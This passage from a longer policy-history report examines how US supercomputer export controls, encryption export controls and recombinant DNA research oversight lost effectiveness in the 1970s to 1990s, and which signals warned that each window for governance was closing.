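### Did the forecast come true?

The government's own check on the forecast was weak. In a May 1998 press release, the Bureau of Export Administration, which ran the controls for the Commerce Department, said the 1995 predictions had "proved correct", describing them as predictions that computers of over 2,000 Mtops would be widely available by 1997. But the study had already put the lower bound at twice that level in 1995. The announcement did not show whether the bound had reached 7,500 Mtops.

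Later figures support the direction of the forecast better than its dates. In 1998 a personal computer with a fast new Intel chip was rated at about 408 Mtops. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, put most new desktop computers of 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000. By 2004 at the latest, anyone could walk into an ordinary shop and buy enough theoretical performance for the 7,000 group, and the fastest desktops exceeded 10,000. This was six or seven years after the calculated dates, but desktops were never the most powerful uncontrollable machines.

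Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) and concluded that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found it increasingly difficult to identify uses that were extremely important, that countries of concern were likely to pursue, and that controls could still severely hold back. They gave no single date for closure. The option closed in stages, as one use after another became possible on machines that nobody could control.

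The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, disputed whether the original study had established uncontrollability. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) said the researchers had offered no empirical evidence for it, had not calculated what better tracking would cost, and had set only vague limits for each feature. It also objected that they had not assessed how countries of concern might use the machines, although the government had asked them to. The study's principal author said the data for such an assessment did not exist.

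The complaint about vagueness is fair, since a limit somewhere between 200 and several thousand units is hard to prove wrong. The researchers could have strengthened their case by sampling machines of different ages and checking how many the manufacturers could still locate, and in what configuration. Government agencies also told GAO they had no evidence that any country of concern had illegally upgraded an American machine. That is only mildly reassuring, because inspectors had no specialised computer training and some countries did not let them in.

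### How the government responded

The government had been slow to adjust the threshold. Commerce published a proposed definition of a supercomputer in December 1988 and did not publish the final one until February 1992. In the mid-1990s, makers of many high-end multiprocessor workstations replaced their models every 18 to 24 months. In the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a computer subpanel called the controls on high-performance machines "rigorous and cumbersome". When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limits because the company's workstations now exceeded them.

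The government was quicker after the Stanford study. It began its review in February 1995 and introduced new rules in January 1996, more than a year before the lower bound was due to pass 7,000 Mtops, so this time the lead time was longer than the response time. The table shows how the threshold changed over the decade. The figure for 2000 comes from a later GAO report, also titled *Export Controls*.

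| Date | Threshold (Mtops) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | The definition of a supercomputer agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition, revised |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Military buyers in countries such as Russia and China |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in those countries |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 | Countries such as Russia and China |

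The 1996 limit for civilian buyers matched the start of the first important group of uses. The limit for military buyers was well below the level that the study had called uncontrollable, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. Exporters also had to check whether a buyer had military links, which was difficult in China because often only the US government had the necessary information. The number of licences fell from 395 in the 1995 financial year to 42 in 1997.

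After the change, American firms sent 17 computers illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, according to GAO. Congress then partly reversed the policy. From 1998 exporters had to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 Mtops to a country such as Russia or China, and officials had ten days to object. The law also required inspections after delivery, but inspectors could confirm only where a computer was, not how it was being used.

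Even so, few sales needed a licence. According to GAO's *Computer Export Controls*, the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999, and only 141 of them (3.4 per cent) required one. A House Select Committee judged in *High Performance Computers* that China had been using such machines for nuclear weapons work.

Officials had mostly used the warning to loosen controls in good time, but they might also have tried to keep controls workable for longer. GAO described proposals to license each machine by the highest performance it could reach with upgrades, and to physically alter exported machines to prevent upgrades. It found that the government had reviewed neither. Manufacturers still knew where most of their machines were, but their main difficulty was tracking how powerful the machines had become. The lower bound therefore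 depended partly on how the government had written the rule, and a different rule might have lowered it for a while.

### Which signals moved

The earliest useful signal was the launch of powerful machines that owners could easily upgrade. Several manufacturers entered this market after 1992, and the performance of these machines rose about a hundredfold in three years. The study assumed that a machine became uncontrollable two years after launch, so each launch gave two years' notice that another level of performance would become uncontrollable. Low entry prices and sales through dealers were also visible at launch, because manufacturers decide both before a model is widely used.

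The number of machines abroad rose later. American firms exported 123 high-performance computers in the 1994 financial year, 301 in 1995, 815 in 1996 and 3,330 in 1997, according to GAO. The total rose from below the range where manufacturers thought tracking became difficult to well inside it, but that range applied to individual product lines and these figures cover all of them. The 1996 and 1997 counts mostly exclude machines below 2,000 Mtops, so actual growth was probably even faster.

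These export figures are a poor indicator after January 1996, because the government's decision to relax the rules probably caused some of the increase. More machines abroad made control harder, which strengthened the case for relaxing the rules again. Using sales as a sign that the window is closing requires separating sales made despite a control from sales made possible by relaxing it.

### The official test that showed no closure

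US law already contained one indicator, foreign availability. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a product met this test if controlled countries could get it without restriction from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so that the American control was ineffective. The government later exempted encryption, but the test still applied to computers.

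The test could give little warning because it measured whether a control had already lost its effect. At best it was a coincident indicator, and any time officials spent on an assessment delayed the result further.

The test also gave a misleading answer for supercomputers. In a companion 1998 report, also titled *Export Controls*, GAO applied it to machines above 2,000 Mtops. American subsidiaries dominated foreign sales. Japan and Germany had controls similar to the American ones, and American firms reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in countries such as Russia and China. GAO concluded that those countries could not get such machines from foreign sources without restriction. The control was still sound by the official measure, three years after the Stanford study had found that machines twice as powerful could not be controlled.

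The two findings are compatible because the legal test concerned foreign suppliers, while the Stanford study mainly covered American machines that buyers could obtain through dealers, buy second-hand or upgrade. Commerce similarly told GAO that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in open global markets. GAO replied that Commerce had recently told Congress that effective controls depended on setting thresholds above foreign availability. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

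Falling prices and mass distribution weakened the export controls while the number of independent suppliers hardly changed, so a government that watched only for new suppliers would have had no warning.

### What Mtops stopped measuring

The Mtops figure also became misleading because it described only a single machine. By 1995, engineers could use free software from the internet to connect workstations into a cluster and divide a task among them. There was no approved way to calculate a cluster's Mtops, and adding up the individual figures was unreliable.

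In one experiment that Goodman and colleagues describe, a weather model ran on up to 16 workstations rated at about 40 Mtops each, or 640 in total. The cluster was four times slower than a single-processor Cray rated at 500, because weather models need processors to exchange data constantly and the network was too slow for that. Other tasks, such as simulating molecules, divide more easily into separate parts. On some of these, clusters of early-1990s workstations outperformed one processor of a newer Cray rated at 1,437. The same rating could therefore overstate or understate what a buyer could do, depending on the task. Any control based on theoretical hardware performance has this problem, including the current American controls on AI chips.

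The researchers largely left clusters out of the lower bound because their usefulness varied so much, but they found that about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programmes they examined could run at least somewhat adequately on clusters or networks of uncontrollable computers. For those programmes, export controls were less effective than the lower bound suggested.

Goodman and colleagues proposed basing the control on a list of important uses, and removing a use once it was possible at similar cost on computers whose export could not be controlled. Officials would also look at features such as memory and the speed of connections between processors. McLoughlin and Fergusson reported that by 2006 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, had replaced Mtops with a measure in teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations per second. American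 legislation was harder to change. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected, by 217 votes to 207, an attempt to repeal the licensing, notification and inspection requirements that Congress had imposed in the 1990s.

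## Encryption export controls

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The United States restricted exports of encryption products for about fifty years and dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000. Unlike a supercomputer, which had to be shipped in a crate, an encryption program could be sent over a telephone line and then copied without limit. It is still disputed whether the controls failed as early and as obviously as one would expect for such a product.

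### A munition measured in bits

After the Second World War, almost all users of encryption were governments and armed forces, so US law classed it as a munition. A company that wanted to sell it abroad needed a State Department licence that named the customer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the decision. Diffie and Landau point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that officials could refuse a licence even if the customer could easily get similar equipment elsewhere.

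*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council review requested by Congress, concluded that the controls served to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would intercept less in the long run whatever they did. The policy should therefore be judged by how much delay it produced.

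In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and a software company, RSA Data Security, agreed to ease exports of mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. The National Research Council could find no technical basis for that number and thought it was probably a political compromise. Stronger products usually still needed a munitions licence, although banks and the foreign offices of American firms could generally get one.

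Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month, which was too little protection for a company's product plans. But even weak encryption would have troubled the NSA if enough people had used it. Interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. An encrypted message stands out when few people encrypt, but once many do, the equipment can no longer pick out which messages to record. Popular programs that encrypted everything by default were therefore a much greater threat to the NSA than a few enthusiasts with unbreakable email.

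### What a longer key does

A key of n bits has 2^n possible values. If a cipher has no hidden weakness, an attacker has to try keys one by one, and on average finds the right one after trying half of them.

Average search time = 2^(n−1) / keys tried per second

The table applies this formula to a machine that tries 88 billion keys a second. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a code-breaking computer with that speed in 1998.

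| Key length | Possible keys | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 4.7 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^19 years |

Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the work of finding it, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) found that encrypting with 128 bits typically takes little more computing than encrypting with 40. A foreign programmer could exceed the export threshold for encryption at almost no cost, whereas a supercomputer maker had to spend heavily to exceed the one for supercomputers.

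If the export limit on key length had risen in step with computing power, it would still have been far below what customers expected by 2000. Blaze and colleagues assumed that the computing power available for a given sum doubles every 18 months, and each doubling lets an attacker break a key one bit longer. A 40-bit limit set in 1992 would therefore have risen to about 45 bits by 2000, when customers around the world expected 128.

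### Signals and policy, 1991 to 2000

The table lists the main signals alongside the policy changes. Lead times are measured to 14 January 2000, when new rules largely removed key length as a test for what companies could export.

| Date | Signal | Change in policy | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | Free email encryption program, PGP, released | | 8 years 7 months |
| 1992 | | Easier exports up to 40 bits | |
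| April 1993 | Survey of foreign products begins | | 6 years 9 months |
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit key broken in 8 days | | About 4½ years |
| January 1996 | Cryptographers publish the cost of breaking keys | | 4 years |
| Mid-1996 | National Research Council recommends easy export of 56-bit products | | About 3½ years |
| 1996 | District court rules for a researcher who wants to publish source code | | Over 3 years |
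| December 1996 | | Move to the Commerce list; 56 bits allowed on conditions | |
| June 1997 | Volunteers break a 56-bit key | | 2 years 7 months |
| December 1997 | Survey reaches 656 foreign products | | 2 years 1 month |
| July 1998 | One machine breaks a 56-bit key in 56 hours | | 18 months |
| September 1998 | | Conditions on 56-bit exports dropped | |
| May 1999 | Appeals court rules for the same researcher | | 8 months |
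| June 1999 | New survey lists 805 foreign products | | 7 months |

These lead times were all longer than the government took to act once it had decided to. It announced the 1996 change in October and had a rule in force by the end of December. The final relaxation took four months from announcement to rule. Reaching a decision could take much longer. The National Research Council describes a minor exemption, for Americans travelling with encryption on their own laptops, that the government promised in February 1994 and issued two years later. Officials agreed that this was far too long.

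The lead times also need careful reading because some of the people producing the signals wanted the controls to end. They publicised their results, such as broken keys, to bring that about.

### Breaking keys in public

In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took just as long with a single graphics computer worth $83,000. Blaze and colleagues calculated that a $400 add-on card could find a key in five hours, for about eight cents a key.

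"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" (1996) estimated that a company spending $300,000 on custom chips could find a 56-bit key, the length used in the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), in three hours on average. Volunteers pooling their computers over the internet broke DES first, and by early 1998 had cut the time to 39 days. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation did it in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The search was somewhat lucky, because it found the key after trying only about a quarter of the possibilities. At the machine's speed of 88 billion keys a second, an average search would have taken 4.7 days, some 30 times longer than the 1996 estimate implied for that budget. The paper was right that a modest organisation could break DES, but it overestimated how fast the first public machine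 would be. Six months later, Electronic Frontier Foundation (1999) reported that the machine and a network of volunteers had together found another key in under 23 hours.

Key-breaking showed that the encryption products American firms could freely export were too weak, and so it measured the burden of the control on exporters and their customers. It was a leading indicator that the window was closing politically, but it gave little evidence about whether the window was closing technically, because it did not show that foreigners could get strong encryption.

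### Trading key length for access

The US government tried to replace its limit on the strength of exported encryption with guaranteed official access to encrypted data. In 1993 it proposed an 80-bit standard with a built-in way for officials to read messages, but few people adopted it. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) then let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's knowledge. The same rule moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses.

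The Commerce Department's *Encryption*, a report on the first year of the new system, says that forty companies had submitted key-recovery plans. But customers showed little interest, and the government abandoned the bargain before the two years were up. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) announced that exporters of 56-bit products no longer needed a key-recovery plan and that some industries could buy products of any strength. Two months earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken DES, a 56-bit cipher, so the government relaxed the 56-bit limit when encryption of that strength no longer offered much protection.

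Courts also threatened the policy. Philip Zimmermann's PGP used keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and a federal grand jury investigated him for more than a year before the case was dropped. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book. Its 1996 rule left printed source code uncontrolled but still required a licence to export the same code on a disk.

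Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that this kind of licensing violated his right to free speech. He won in a district court and again on appeal, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case. The panel never heard it, because the government relaxed the rules and persuaded the court that nothing remained to decide. For officials, the case was a warning that a defeat in the Supreme Court could suddenly close the window for controlling source code, on a date they could not predict.

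### Counting foreign products

Opponents of the controls relied heavily on counts of foreign encryption products. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began a count in April 1993 and had found 656 products in 29 countries by December 1997. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues at George Washington University updated the count in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999). They posted a request for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, went through trade publications and searched the web, which produced most of the new entries. In three weeks they raised the total to 805 products in 35 countries. They also counted 512 foreign companies that made or distributed such products.

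The count was useful evidence that many countries had the necessary skill. So was the competition to design a successor to DES, in which 10 of the 15 candidates came from outside the United States. But the count was a poor measure of how far strong encryption had spread. Only 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, definitely used a cipher that Hoffman and colleagues classed as strong. The total had risen over 17 months by exactly the number of newly found products, so apparently nothing had been removed, and a list like that can hardly ever shrink. Part of the growth may reflect better searching. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, helped pay for the survey.

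The survey's main limitation is that it recorded no sales or user numbers for most entries, so a program with a dozen customers counted as much as one with a million. A product description also does not show that the encryption is sound. When the National Research Council examined the earlier survey, the surveyors had obtained fewer than 10 per cent of the products whose brochures they held. The Council's committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious mistakes, including a British product that accepted a one-character key. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American security products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues also judged the quality to be similar.

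### An indicator removed by presidential order

The supercomputer case depended partly on foreign availability, the legal test of whether buyers could get a comparable product from abroad. The law required officials to consider foreign availability for goods on the Commerce list, but the State Department could ignore it for munitions. Encryption's transfer to the Commerce list in December 1996 should therefore have subjected it to the test for the first time, but President Clinton's order for the transfer exempted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* still contained the exemption in May 2026, after the controls it protected had ended.

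Clinton gave two reasons. He had determined that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from other countries. He also said officials could not discuss foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. He did not specify the information, but a ruling that a foreign product was as good as an American one might well have revealed which products' encryption the NSA could break. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign products when deciding on a licence, but did not have to act on what he found.

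The first reason has merit. If most foreign customers buy American software anyway, weakening that software keeps much of the world's traffic readable, even though a determined buyer could find something stronger. The control might therefore have counted as ineffective under the standard test while still achieving much of its purpose. Quantity would have been no obstacle to that finding, since anyone can copy a program, so the argument would have been about quality, on which the government and its critics disagreed. In *Encryption*, the Commerce Department said that claims of widespread foreign availability were inaccurate and that American products were generally superior.

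The second reason made the government's judgement impossible to check. Officials could have replaced the flawed test with a better public one, such as the share of foreign internet traffic or business software that used strong encryption. Instead, one side in the public debate cited product counts and the other offered assurances.

### Futile from the start, or a successful delay?

On one reading, the controls were futile by 1991 at the latest. Anyone with an internet connection and some skill could download PGP. The National Research Council estimated that probably hundreds of thousands of people could obtain encryption software this way. Border guards could not tell which disks held encryption programs, and one smuggled copy could supply a whole country. American firms could also avoid the rules legally, for example by selling a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which then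 added it and sold the result. Major powers designed their own ciphers, so the controls had never kept strong encryption from them.

On the other reading, the controls worked for as long as people mostly used whatever encryption came with their software. American firms dominated that market. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, found no general-purpose software from foreign makers that included encryption. Because maintaining two versions of a product is expensive, American firms often sold the weak version everywhere. The downloadable version of the Netscape browser was limited to 40-bit encryption, and far more Americans used it than the stronger version sold in shops. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. The FBI told the committee that export controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States,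 where no law restricted it.

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls and worked for a computer company that stood to gain from their removal, still conclude that the policy "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years. But the controls may not have caused the low use of encryption. The National Research Council noted that few people used encryption in the United States either, and thought a general lack of interest in security was probably part of the reason. The comparison with the United States is imperfect, though, because the controls had weakened products there too.

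The evidence favours the second reading for mass-market software and the first for people with the skill or motive to look further. Nobody knows how many years of delay the controls produced, because nobody can observe the 1990s without them. The delay also left ordinary users and companies with weaker protection against thieves and foreign spies, and the committee concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages.

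### Who decided that the window had closed

The window for controlling encryption exports closed at different times for different targets. Export controls never worked against major powers, and they stopped working against skilled individuals around 1991. They still restricted mass-market products in 1999, when the government gave them up.

The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999) allowed exports of encryption of any key length to non-government buyers after a technical review, except in seven states that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said his department had written the first draft of the new strategy, and denied that it was a relaxation. Attorney General Janet Reno also denied it, although minutes earlier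 she had told reporters that the announcement "substantially relaxes export controls". The government kept the reviews, required reports on where stronger products went, and could still refuse sales to foreign governments. It also asked Congress to fund a centre to help police deal with encrypted evidence.

Diffie and Landau call the decision a capitulation. A bill to free encryption exports had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction, and the new rules let the administration avoid losing control of the policy altogether. Electronic commerce needed strong encryption, and so did the armed forces, which wanted to save money by buying commercial software. This evidence points to political closure, because officials could still have enforced a limit on Microsoft or Netscape, but the consequences of doing so were no longer acceptable.

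Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, was also making the controls harder to enforce. Programmers in several countries were writing it together, so officials had no single manufacturer to license. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreigners could add it. Cooperation with other governments was weakening too. In 1998 the United States had persuaded 32 other countries to accept common limits, but European governments grew suspicious after reports that an American-led surveillance network was intercepting commercial communications. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on exports among its members and close partners, and the United States followed in July.

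### Signals that misled

The release of PGP and the early product counts were false alarms about mass-market software, where encryption remained mostly weak for years afterwards. PGP was a coincident indicator for skilled users, because the control failed against them as soon as the program was available.

Demand forecasts were also misleading. For many years before the National Research Council reported, analysts had predicted a surge in demand for encryption that had not come. The council's committee still predicted one, reasoning that networked products often spread slowly until enough people use them and then very fast, so a straight-line projection of past sales would miss the change. Estimates of lost exports were no more reliable, and the committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100.

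The number of licence refusals understated the effect of the export controls. In the first nine months under the Commerce Department, officials rejected only 20 of the 1,488 applications they received. But firms that expected a refusal often left strong encryption out of their products or never applied, and licensing statistics did not include those decisions.

A more informative signal came from foreign firms that sold stronger encryption than American firms could export. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program that gave 128-bit protection to people using 40-bit American browsers. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in those browsers. The *New York Times* reported in April 1997 that American restrictions were helping Brokat. By September 1998, 16 months before the United States relaxed those restrictions,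 Brokat had half of the European internet banking market, according to a government advisory committee whose findings Hoffman and colleagues reproduce. Unlike the product counts, Brokat's sales showed that customers in an important mass market were replacing weak American encryption with something stronger.

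## Recombinant DNA research

The method of joining DNA from different sources spread between laboratories through journal articles and shared samples, and by 1976 one of its inventors had co-founded a company to exploit it. American officials had no chokepoint like a computer factory, but they supervised the research for years through the grants that paid for it. Congress considered a law covering everyone, including private firms, when few firms were using the method, but never passed one.

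### Why the inventors paused

A restriction enzyme is a protein that cuts DNA at a particular sequence. In 1972, Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated one called EcoRI, which leaves short "sticky" ends on each piece it cuts. Because these ends match, a scientist can use EcoRI to join a toad gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry. The scientist then puts the plasmid into a bacterium, usually *E. coli*, which copies the toad gene along with its own DNA. With some genes, the bacteria also make the corresponding protein, such as human insulin.

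Scientists began to worry before the enzyme EcoRI was available. In 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that her instructor telephoned Berg to object, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment. In 1973, Boyer told a conference that he could splice DNA from different sources, and the participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger.

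In July 1974, the academy's committee, chaired by Berg, published an open letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose joint experiments had caused much of the alarm. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, researchers everywhere observed the pause.

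The aim was to prevent accidents, and deliberate misuse received much less attention. In 1982 the government's advisory committee declined to add to its rules a ban on developing biological weapons because a 1972 treaty already prohibited them.

### Rules attached to grants

In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how work could resume. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without the restrictions that one panel had proposed. Maxine Singer, an organiser, asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening, lawyers described the lawsuits that might follow an injury and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might get the final say over experiments. According to Fredrickson, these warnings made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they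 had started. The next morning they approved the organisers' statement, with four or five votes against.

The statement matched precautions to the suspected danger of each experiment. These included physical precautions, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as using weakened bacteria or viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, had set up an advisory committee at the request of Berg and colleagues. It met the day after Asilomar and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The government had responded within seven months of the letter. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, and the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* describes them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines set four levels of containment, the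 highest of which required airlocks and protective clothing.

According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, the guidelines at first bound only researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies then agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded. Private companies did not have to follow them, though most chose to.

Fredrickson, then director of NIH, preferred guidelines to regulations partly because they were easier to revise. But the 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revision. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, suggests in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this omission may have caused more trouble than the strictness of the rules, because people could mistake any proposed change for a violation.

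### A city acts and Congress does not

In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, tried to stop recombinant DNA research at Harvard, warning that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". Time's *Doomsday* reports that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to suspend experiments at the third containment level while an eight-member citizens' board studied the matter. In February 1977, the city council overrode Vellucci and let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's. A city could evidently still halt such research within its borders, but the council chose not to prolong the suspension.

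Congress considered going further, with at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The most restrictive would have stopped all the research until someone had assessed the risk. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license laboratories, send inspectors and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Kennedy's bill got through committee, but the Senate set it aside in October 1977. A House bill also got through committee in 1978 but never reached the floor.

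Accounts differ on why the bills failed. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House subcommittee paper from early 1978, Zimmerman blames a flood of procedural amendments and scientists who misunderstood administrative law. He says the subcommittees, the White House, NIH and most scientists had always agreed that NIH's safety standards should apply to everyone. But he was promoting a new bill, so he had a reason to play down the opposition. The National Library of Medicine describes a Congress divided among members who wanted strong penalties, those who trusted scientists to regulate themselves and those who preferred to leave the matter to local governments.

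Universities lobbied hard for a federal law that would override local rules like those in Cambridge, and environmental groups lobbied against one. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support from the House bill after an amendment weakened the language on federal standards. Some of the bill's most influential supporters therefore wanted it mainly to protect themselves from stricter rules.

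Zimmerman also describes a way to regulate private firms without a new law. An existing statute let the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare issue and enforce rules to control communicable diseases. After a two-month review, the administration concluded that this option was legal, but many officials feared it would set a precedent for regulating other activities. The government chose not to use the statute, which could have covered every laboratory in the country. This is the best evidence that the window closed for political reasons.

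### How beliefs about the risk changed

While Congress debated, scientists were becoming less worried. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. At Asilomar, two British scientists had already presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977, participants at a conference in Falmouth concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12 turning into a dangerous gut pathogen. Experiments under the guidelines had also caused no known harm.

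NIH relaxed its rules in stages. Revised guidelines took effect around the end of 1978. In January 1980, NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. That year David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, helped propose making the guidelines voluntary. The advisory committee rejected the idea in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

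Interest groups influenced policy alongside scientific opinion. Wright's *Molecular Politics* presents American and British regulation as the result of a struggle for control among such groups, including corporations and scientists. Scientific opinion is hard to separate from self-interest here, because many of the experts who judged the risk also wanted to do the experiments. Their judgement has held up well so far. The National Library of Medicine reports that three decades of research produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident. But nobody could have known that in 1977, and being right doesn't show that the experts were disinterested.

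### The spread of the method

The table sets the main signs of spread beside the rules.

| Date | Sign of spread | Rule or political decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Boyer's laboratory isolates EcoRI and shares it | |
| July 1974 | | Scientists call for a pause |
| November 1974 | Stanford applies for a patent on the basic method | |
| February 1975 | | Asilomar; NIH adopts interim rules |
| 1976 | Boyer's company, Genentech, founded | NIH guidelines; Cambridge moratorium |
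| 1977 | Scientists copy a rat insulin gene in bacteria | Cambridge moratorium ends; Senate sets its bill aside |
| December 1978 | | First major relaxation |
| 1980 | Supreme Court allows patents on engineered organisms | Two further relaxations |
| July 1981 | | K-12 research exempted |
| 1982 | First drug made with the method, human insulin, approved | Rules stay mandatory for NIH-funded institutions |

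Stanford filed its patent application nearly three years before the Senate set its bill aside. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that the university filed during the pause and argued that a patent would help control how people used the technology, but he finds little evidence that it did. According to Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, General Electric already held three patents in the field while Congress was drafting its bills, and Stanford and the University of California had applications pending.

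Entrenchment could have begun before there was much of an industry, because universities were the main users of the method and also sought to own it through patents. There is less evidence that firms opposed the bills in 1977 than there is of university lobbying, and the National Library of Medicine describes the number of private laboratories using the method as small.

Firms had no general duty to report their research, so the government had no full count of the laboratories it did not fund, and officials could not have followed the growth of private research closely. A January 1980 Senate bill would have required anyone not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their genetic engineering work, but Congress took no action on it.

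### Was the spread a false alarm?

NIH could still enforce its rules through grants even as recombinant DNA methods spread to many countries and became the basis of an industry. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients with recombinant DNA, one in Israel and one in Italy. NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted his ability to win new ones for three years. It could do this even though he had treated the patients abroad, because his laboratory depended on American public money.

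NIH's committee also extended its oversight to new uses after the method had spread, and a governance option is still open if officials can do this. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted their plans for large-scale production. In 1984 and 1985 a working group of the committee wrote guidelines for putting genes into patients, and the first authorised experiment followed in 1990.

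Some evidence counts against this view. Yi points out that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the race to clone insulin, and he doubts that anyone regulated the technology effectively. By exempting K-12, NIH had also given up supervising most experiments in detail, so the remaining oversight was much narrower. Above all, the feared hazards never appeared. If a single escaped organism could have started an epidemic, a system that allowed even a few violations might have failed completely.

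The spread of the method seemed to predict that Congress would lose the option of passing a statute, but it does not explain the loss well. A law would still have been workable in 1977, when there were few private laboratories to inspect. Nobody officially declared the option closed. Reasonable dates are October 1977 for the licensing bill and the end of that Congress in 1978 for the milder House version. Falling estimates of risk were a better signal that the political opportunity was closing, but they gave little notice. By the time of the Falmouth conference, Congress had been considering legislation for at least a year, and the Senate set its bill aside in the same year as the conference.

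The share of research that the government paid for would have been a better indicator for the grant system. Walters thinks NIH's oversight worked partly because most funding for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s was federal. He also gives later figures for health research as a whole, which readers can use to calculate the federal share of combined government and industry spending.

1986: $6.8 billion / ($6.8 billion + $6.2 billion) = 52 per cent

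1995: $13.4 billion / ($13.4 billion + $18.6 billion) = 42 per cent

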